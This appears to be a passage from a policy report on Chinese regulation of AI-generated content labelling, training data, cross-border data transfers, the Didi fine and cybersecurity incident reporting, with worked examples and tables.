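The standards are most precise about format, and specify the height of a label placed in a corner. But OCPL points out that no binding standard sets how accurately a platform must detect unlabelled AI content, and that the rules do not clearly define what counts as confusing the public.

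### A video with and without its metadata

Suppose someone makes a video with a Chinese AI service and uploads it to a social platform. The service has put a visible label in the corner and an "AIGC" entry in the metadata. The entry contains the value 1, which means AI-generated content, the service's name and an ID number for the video.

If the metadata is intact, the platform reads it and classes the video as confirmed AI content, whatever the uploader declares. The platform must then tell viewers that the video is AI-generated. It also adds its own name and content number to the metadata.

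If the uploader first exports the video through editing software that drops the metadata, the result under Article 6 of the labelling measures depends on the other evidence.

| Metadata | Uploader declares AI use | Platform finds a visible label or other traces | Notice to viewers | Value in metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Yes or no | Yes or no | Confirmed | 1 |
| Stripped | Yes | Yes or no | Possible | 2 |
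| Stripped | No | Yes | Suspected | 3 |
| Stripped | No | No | None | None |

It seems odd that an uploader who admits to using AI gets only a "possible" notice, and that a visible label reading "AI-generated" leads only to "suspected". The categories record what kind of evidence the platform has and are a poor guide to how likely it is that AI made the video. In the last case, the platform has nothing to act on, although the uploader has still broken a separate duty to declare AI content.

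Luo describes the "possible" category as content that "the user reports" as AI-generated. "The user" here seems to mean the uploader rather than a viewer making a complaint. The measures use the same verb for the declaration uploaders must make when they publish, and OCPL also reads the category as self-disclosure. A viewer's complaint might still lead a platform to look for traces of AI generation.

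Yu says the rules do not oblige platforms to detect AI content, whereas OCPL says platforms must actively detect it. The text supports a position between the two, since platforms must check the metadata but must mark content as suspected AI content only once they have found traces of AI generation. A platform with a weak detector could therefore comply with Article 6 and still let many AI videos through without a notice.

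### Compliance and enforcement

Linklaters reported that Tencent, Douyin, Weibo and DeepSeek were among the large companies that had announced labelling measures by the week the rules took effect. Yu reported that in the first four months the main AI services labelled more than 150 billion items, while the main social platforms added notices to more than 220 million. In a survey by TC260's secretariat one month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of respondents had clearly noticed more labels and 60% found them helpful.

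These figures show that companies built labelling systems and used them on a huge scale, but they do not measure what share of AI content goes unlabelled, which matters more for deception. Yu also says, without giving a measurement, that the rules have left less room for false information.

In early June 2026, nine months after the rules took effect, OCPL's researcher still came across many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and Xiaohongshu (also known as Rednote). The check was informal, so we can't tell from it how common unlabeled videos are. Detection is especially hard when AI has changed only part of a real picture. OCPL cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully AI-made images but 55% on partly edited ones. Platforms also wrongly label human-made work as AI-generated, and some digital artists now livestream their work to prove that they made it themselves.

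Regulators have repeatedly acted against apps and users over missing AI labels. On November 25, 2025, the CAC announced warnings, correction orders and removals from app stores, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. In February 2026, it reported penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026).

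The best-known case, on April 28, 2026, concerned three services of ByteDance, the owner of Douyin and TikTok. The CAC found that the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and the AI video site Jimeng had not labelled content effectively. Reuters reported that the CAC summoned and warned the companies responsible, ordered corrections and imposed penalties it did not specify. According to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026), the CAC based the case on the Cybersecurity Law, the Generative AI Measures and the labelling measures. The labelling measures set no fines, so regulators have to rely on other laws for penalties.

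In July the CAC confirmed that short-video platforms had acted against poor labelling under a policy from May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed short video platforms took measures* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by September 2 the wider campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items and penalised over 49,000 accounts. These totals also cover false information, impersonation and content harmful to children, so they are a poor measure of labelling enforcement. The number of items removed is also small compared with the more than 130 million videos that OCPL estimates people upload to the Chinese internet each day.

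### Removing labels

The 2025 measures forbid anyone to remove labels maliciously or to supply tools for doing so, but labels are easy to remove in practice. Taking a screenshot, changing the file format or uploading the file again can strip the metadata, and OCPL found watermark removers on GitHub and for sale on Taobao. Some AI companies offer tools that remove their own visible labels. The optional watermarks would survive a simple change of metadata, but strong compression or regenerating the image with AI can damage them.

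Providers also have a commercial reason to offer unmarked content. OCPL reports that Jimeng puts a visible watermark on videos for free users but not for paying users. Article 9 allows this if the user asks and the provider meets the conditions on agreements and logs. The CAC did not explain exactly what Jimeng had done wrong in April, so the case does not settle whether such a paid tier is acceptable.

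Services for foreign markets leave another gap in labeling. ByteDance's overseas video service Seedance 2.0 produces videos without a watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a virtual private network (VPN). If they strip any metadata and upload a video to a Chinese platform without declaring it as AI-generated, the platform can rely only on its own detection to identify it.

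## Using data for AI, sending it abroad and reporting incidents

Providers must be able to show inspectors records of the data used to train their models. Article 7 of the Generative AI Measures requires this data, and any foundation model (a large general-purpose model) they build on, to come from "legitimate sources". Providers may not infringe intellectual property, and they need consent or another legal basis to use personal information. They must also work to improve the data's accuracy, objectivity and diversity.

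The April 2023 draft was stricter about training data quality than the final version, which requires effort rather than a specific result. According to Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI* (2023), the draft required training data to be accurate, objective and sufficiently diverse, which hardly any large collection of web text could achieve.

Luo and colleagues found it unclear how a developer should carry out these duties while building a model, and what documents regulators would accept as proof. A company that has collected a billion web pages cannot produce a licence for each one. TC260's requirements of early 2024 partly resolve this by listing the licences, contracts and collection records that a provider should hold.

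If people label the training data by hand, Article 8 requires the provider to write clear and practical rules for them, assess the quality of their work and check samples. Article 11 limits what a provider may do with its users' conversations, an obvious source of new training data. Luo and her co-authors summarize it as barring providers from storing users' inputs in a form that identifies them, or passing the inputs to others. The Chinese text bans only unlawful storage and sharing, so a provider has to look to the data laws to find out what is unlawful.

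### The PIPL and the GDPR

The PIPL is the most important of those laws for personal data. In *Analyzing China's PIPL and How It Compares to the EU's GDPR* (Inside Privacy, 2021), Luo and her colleague Zhijing Yu write that the two laws define personal information in similar ways, and that both apply to companies outside the jurisdiction that serve or analyse people inside it. The laws differ on several points that affect a company's costs.

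| Point | PIPL | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| "Legitimate interests" as a legal basis | No | Yes |
| Time to answer a person's request | "Timely" | Usually one month |
| Serious risk left after an impact assessment | No duty to consult the regulator | Duty to consult |
| Storage inside the territory | Required for critical infrastructure and large data holders | No general duty |
| Highest fine | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue | 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover |

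The difference that matters most for AI is that the PIPL has no "legitimate interests" basis. Under the GDPR, a company can use personal data for a legitimate interest of its own unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh it. The PIPL allows use without consent for a contract with the person, staff management, legal duties, emergencies and news reporting. It also allows use of information that is already lawfully public, "within a reasonable scope". This basis best fits text from the open web, but the PIPL does not specify whether training a commercial model is reasonable.

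The PIPL also requires a company to get separate consent, not just a general "I agree" at sign-up, to share, publish or export personal information, or to handle sensitive information such as medical records, bank details and data about children under 14.

Luo and Yu note that the PIPL does not specify whether fines of up to 5% of revenue are based on worldwide revenue or revenue in China. A foreign company with revenue of 100 billion yuan worldwide and 2 billion in China could be fined up to 5 billion yuan on the first reading and 100 million on the second.

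### Data export from 2017 to 2023

China's general restrictions on data export began with Article 37 of the Cybersecurity Law. The article covers operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning systems that could harm national security or the public if damaged. These operators must store personal information and important data in China, and they need a security assessment before sending any of it abroad.

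In April 2017, seven weeks before the law took effect, the CAC proposed to extend these duties to all "network operators", a term that could cover every business that uses a network, according to Covington's *China Seeks Public Comments on Draft Regulation on Cross-Border Data Transfer* (2017). Each operator would have to assess its own transfers, and an industry regulator would then assess any that involved more than 500,000 people or exceeded 1,000 gigabytes. The size limit was a crude measure of risk, since factory video could exceed it while a file of customers' bank details would be far smaller.

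The CAC dropped the size limit in a revised draft in May, along with the general duty to store data in China. Covington's *China Releases Near-final Draft of Regulation on Cross-border Data Transfers* (2017), which lists Luo among its contacts, described the text as probably final because the planned start date was less than two weeks away. But the CAC did not adopt that draft, and in June 2019 it published a new one that covered only personal information.

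Inside Privacy's *China Seeks Public Comments on Draft Measures on Security Assessment* (2019) describes a much stricter scheme. Every network operator would have had to apply to its provincial cyberspace office before exporting any amount of personal information. It would have had to apply separately for each recipient and renew the assessment every two years. Luo and her co-authors likened the contract in the draft to the EU's standard contractual clauses, which are ready-made terms for sending personal data out of the EU. Both gave people a right to claim compensation for misuse of their data abroad.

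The CAC never finalised that draft either, but the PIPL kept the idea of a contract. Article 38 offers three routes for exporting personal information:

- an export assessment run by the CAC
- a standard contract with the recipient abroad
- certification by an approved body.

Critical infrastructure operators and companies with large amounts of personal information must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before sending personal information abroad. All exporters must also tell people about the transfer and carry out an impact assessment beforehand. Luo and Yu list separate consent as another general condition, although the CAC later indicated that exporters need it only if consent is their legal basis for using the data.

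The PIPL took effect in November 2021, before the CAC had written the rules for these routes. The export assessment became available in September 2022 and the standard contract in June 2023.

Inside Privacy's *China Releases Measures for a Security Assessment of Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2022) reports that the 2022 rules required an export assessment for critical infrastructure operators, exporters of important data and any exporter that handled the personal information of more than one million people. The rules also required one for any company that had exported data on more than 100,000 people, or sensitive data on more than 10,000, since January 1 of the previous year.

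The company first assesses the transfer itself and applies through the provincial office, which has 5 working days to check that the application is complete. The national CAC has 7 working days to accept it and 45 to decide, so a simple case can take

5 + 7 + 45 = 57 working days,

or more than eleven weeks, and the CAC can extend the last period. Approval lasted two years.

The standard contract is quicker, but companies may only add terms to it, not change the substance of the CAC's wording. The recipient must answer Chinese regulators' questions about its use of the data and tell the exporter at once if its own government demands access. An American company that signs the contract could therefore have duties to authorities in both countries. Companies may not split a large transfer into smaller ones to avoid an export assessment, according to Inside Privacy's *China Finalizes Standard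 Contract for Cross-Border Transfers of Personal Information* (2023). As of February 2023, Luo and her co-authors knew of no company that had sought certification.

### The exemptions of March 2024

On September 28, 2023, the CAC proposed relaxing these rules. Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Significant Changes to Cross-Border Transfer Rules* (2023) describes the draft as lowering the thresholds for an export assessment. This wording is confusing because the draft raised the main threshold from 100,000 people to one million, which reduced the burden on companies.

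The final provisions took effect on March 22, 2024. They followed complaints from foreign businesses that the old rules were disrupting their operations, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Loosens Cross-Border Data Rules on Business Pressure* (2024). The CAC also put "promotion" before "regulation" in the final title, reversing the order in the draft. WilmerHale's *China Finalizes Rules to Ease Data Export Compliance Burden* (2024) describes this as a shift, "at least nominally", towards helping data to flow.

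In *China Eases Restrictions on Cross-Border Data Flows* (Inside Privacy, 2024), Luo and Dan explain the changes. A company no longer needs any of the three routes for a person's data that it must send abroad to carry out a contract with them, such as a hotel booking or a payment. The same applies to staff data needed for cross-border personnel management, and to data needed in emergencies. Companies can also freely send abroad data that contains neither personal information nor important data. Free trade zones may draw up "negative lists" of the data that still needs one of the routes, and exempt the rest.

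For other exports, the route depends on how many people's data a company has sent abroad since January 1 of the current year.

| People whose data the company has exported | Ordinary personal information | Sensitive personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10,000 | Exempt | Standard contract or certification |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | Exempt | Export assessment |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | Standard contract or certification | Export assessment |
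| 1 million or more | Export assessment | Export assessment |

For example, a retailer that does not run critical infrastructure might send personal information about 150,000 Chinese customers to its head office abroad for market research. The data is neither sensitive nor important. Under the 2022 rules, the retailer needed an export assessment because the data covered more than 100,000 people. Under the 2024 rules, a standard contract or certification is enough for between 100,000 and one million people.

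Small changes in the facts can change the result. If 60,000 of the 150,000 people are in the data only because they ordered goods from abroad, the contract exemption covers them and they don't count toward the threshold. The remaining 90,000 are below it, so the retailer is exempt. But if the data also includes health information about 10,000 people, the retailer needs an export assessment.

The shorter counting period also helps companies. Under the 2022 rules, a company that exported the data of 60,000 different people in each of two years reached a total of 120,000 and needed an export assessment in the second year. It now counts only the current year's 60,000 and is exempt. The CAC also dropped the rule based on how much data a company holds in China, which required an app with two million Chinese users to get an export assessment before sending even 500 users' details abroad.

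### Exporting data to train AI

Luo and Dan predicted in their August 2023 guide that exporting Chinese data to train AI models "will likely become more burdensome", and the CAC published its draft exemptions less than six weeks later.

The forecast was wrong for some training data. A manufacturer can now send machine readings from a Chinese factory abroad to train a maintenance model without using any of the three routes, as long as the authorities have not classed the readings as important data. A company can also export ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people a year for training without using those routes.

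The changes helped much less with large datasets. The exemptions for particular purposes are a poor fit for model training, because a company can usually provide a chatbot to a user without training its next model on that person's messages. The company therefore has to rely on the thresholds. A popular chatbot's logs could easily cover a million people, and users often write about their health or money. Sensitive information about 10,000 of them is enough to require an export assessment. The main improvement is that approval now lasts three years instead of two. Luo and Dan got the direction of the rules wrong, but exporting a large set of Chinese users' conversations remained about as hard as it was when they wrote.

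Exporting any quantity of important data still requires an assessment. Under the 2024 provisions, a company has to apply only if a regulator has told it, or announced publicly, that its data is important. Companies therefore don't have to guess, but a dataset can become subject to assessment when an agency publishes a new list. The CAC can still investigate high-risk transfers that don't need advance approval.

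Beijing's free trade zone published a negative list in 2024 that covers AI training data, among other fields. WilmerHale's *China Finalizes the Network Data Security Management Regulations* (2024) gives some of the list's criteria for important data. They include ordinary personal information about more than 10 million people and sensitive information about more than one million, or more than 100,000 for categories such as health records and financial accounts. These specific thresholds help developers plan, but only companies established in the zone can use the list.

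### The Network Data Security Management Regulations

In September 2024 the State Council issued the Network Data Security Management Regulations, which took effect on January 1, 2025. Article 35 repeats the exemptions for contracts, staff data and emergencies, which gives them more legal authority than the CAC's own provisions could. It also adds an exemption for transfers needed to meet legal duties, though WilmerHale notes that it is unclear whether these include duties under foreign law.

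The regulations contain little on AI training data. Article 19 requires providers of generative AI services to strengthen the security of training data and its processing, and to take effective measures against security risks, but it sets no thresholds or tests. Article 24 may have more practical effect on developers that collect text from the web. If a company's automated tools collect unnecessary personal information, or collect personal information without the required consent, the company must delete or anonymise it. Anonymisation under the PIPL must be irreversible, so replacing names with code numbers would not be enough if the company kept the key.

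Luo does not appear to have published an analysis of these regulations. In late July 2026, her author page on Inside Privacy listed none.

Other commentators disagree about how much companies should worry. The WilmerHale lawyers emphasise the rules that the State Council relaxed after its 2021 draft. Companies now take on certain important-data duties, such as appointing a security officer, when they hold personal information on more than 10 million people, up from one million. A company that shares important data with another firm can assess the risks itself and no longer needs a regulator's approval, although exports of important data still go through the CAC. The definition of important data is also narrower, covering only data whose leak could "directly" harm national security or the public.

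The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing's Latest Data Security Regulations Create Framework for Broad Domestic and Extraterritorial* (2024), from an American research institute, is much warier. It acknowledges other legal observers' optimism but points to the legal risks that remain after data has left China. Under Article 2, anyone who processes data abroad in a way that harms China's national security, its public interest or its citizens' rights can face legal action. Companies must also submit to a security review if their processing "may affect" national security, a vague test. Individuals can sue too, and the Guangzhou Internet Court had already held that they may take a company directly to court over unauthorised use of their data.

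The two assessments can be reconciled, because WilmerHale mostly describes the paperwork before a data export and Jamestown the legal risk afterwards. A company can have less paperwork and still face that risk. Jamestown is less convincing on what changed in 2024, because the PIPL already covered foreign companies that serve people in China and already let individuals sue, as Luo and Yu explained in 2021.

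### The Didi fine

The best-known enforcement case came before the easing. On July 2, 2021, regulators opened a cybersecurity review of Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company. Luo reported on Inside Privacy that two days later the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi's app for illegally collecting personal information, and that the company could not register new users during the review. Didi had reportedly ignored government warnings to delay its stock market listing, according to DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe 'Despicable' Data Abuses* (2022).

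A year later the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and its chief executive and president one million yuan each. It was China's largest data protection penalty at the time, according to The Record's *China cybersecurity agency fines ride-hailing giant Didi $1.2 billion for data issues* (2022). In *China Imposes $1.2 Billion Fine for Data Violations* (2022), Luo reports that the CAC found 16 violations. Didi had illegally collected screenshots from passengers' photo albums, the contents of their clipboards, lists of their apps and facial recognition data. It had also failed to explain properly why it processed 19 types of personal information.

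The size of the fine points to the PIPL's 5% limit, since the alternative maximum of 50 million yuan is far too low. On that basis, Didi's annual revenue must have been at least

8.026 billion ÷ 0.05 = 160.5 billion yuan.

The CAC dated Didi's first violations to 2015, before any of the three data laws existed. (Luo says May, while Simmons & Simmons' *China fines Didi USD 1.18 billion for data violations* says June.) The CAC treated the violations as continuing, so they breached each law once it took effect. An AI developer that still uses personal data it gathered years ago could face the same argument.

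The violations Luo lists concern collection and explanation, and none involves exporting data. The case therefore shows how heavily the CAC can punish a large company, but gives little evidence of how the CAC enforces the export rules. Luo and her co-authors expected that enforcement to begin gradually when they wrote about the standard contract in February 2023.

### The amended Cybersecurity Law and incident reports

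In October 2025, the legislature added the Cybersecurity Law's first article on AI. It commits the state to supporting basic research, algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening ethical norms and safety oversight. It also encourages the use of AI in cybersecurity. As Luo notes on Inside Privacy (2025), the article has no detailed policies or means of carrying them out, so AI companies cannot yet derive specific duties from it.

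Other amendments have more immediate effects. Fines for the most serious violations can now reach 10 million yuan for a company and one million for an individual. The law used to cover activity abroad only if it harmed critical infrastructure, but now covers any that endangers China's network security. In serious cases the authorities can freeze assets. The wider scope somewhat supports Jamestown's concern about the reach of Chinese law, although Luo discusses the change in connection with cyberattacks, not ordinary data processing.

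New rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on November 1, 2025, two months before the amended law. They sort incidents into four levels of severity, and the duty to report starts at the level called "relatively major". A leak of one million people's personal information reaches that level, as does a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan. Luo gives three deadlines:

- a preliminary report within 4 hours of discovery
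- a full report within 72 hours
- an analysis of the incident within 30 days of its resolution.

Suppose a chatbot company in Shanghai discovers at 10 pm on a Friday that the account details of 1.2 million users have leaked. Its preliminary report is due by 2 am on Saturday. If the 72-hour deadline for the full report also runs from discovery, that report is due by 10 pm on Monday. The company would need to decide in advance who may contact the regulator at night, because four hours leaves little time to find a lawyer and work out how many people the leak affects.

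The reporting rules cover operators that build or run networks in China, or provide services through networks there. Luo reads them as covering only incidents inside the country, so a breach of a server abroad may fall outside them even if the data belongs to Chinese users. But the PIPL has its own duty to report leaks, which can apply to companies abroad. Companies and the people responsible can be penalized for reporting late, falsely or not at all. A company that reports promptly and openly may receive a lighter penalty or none.
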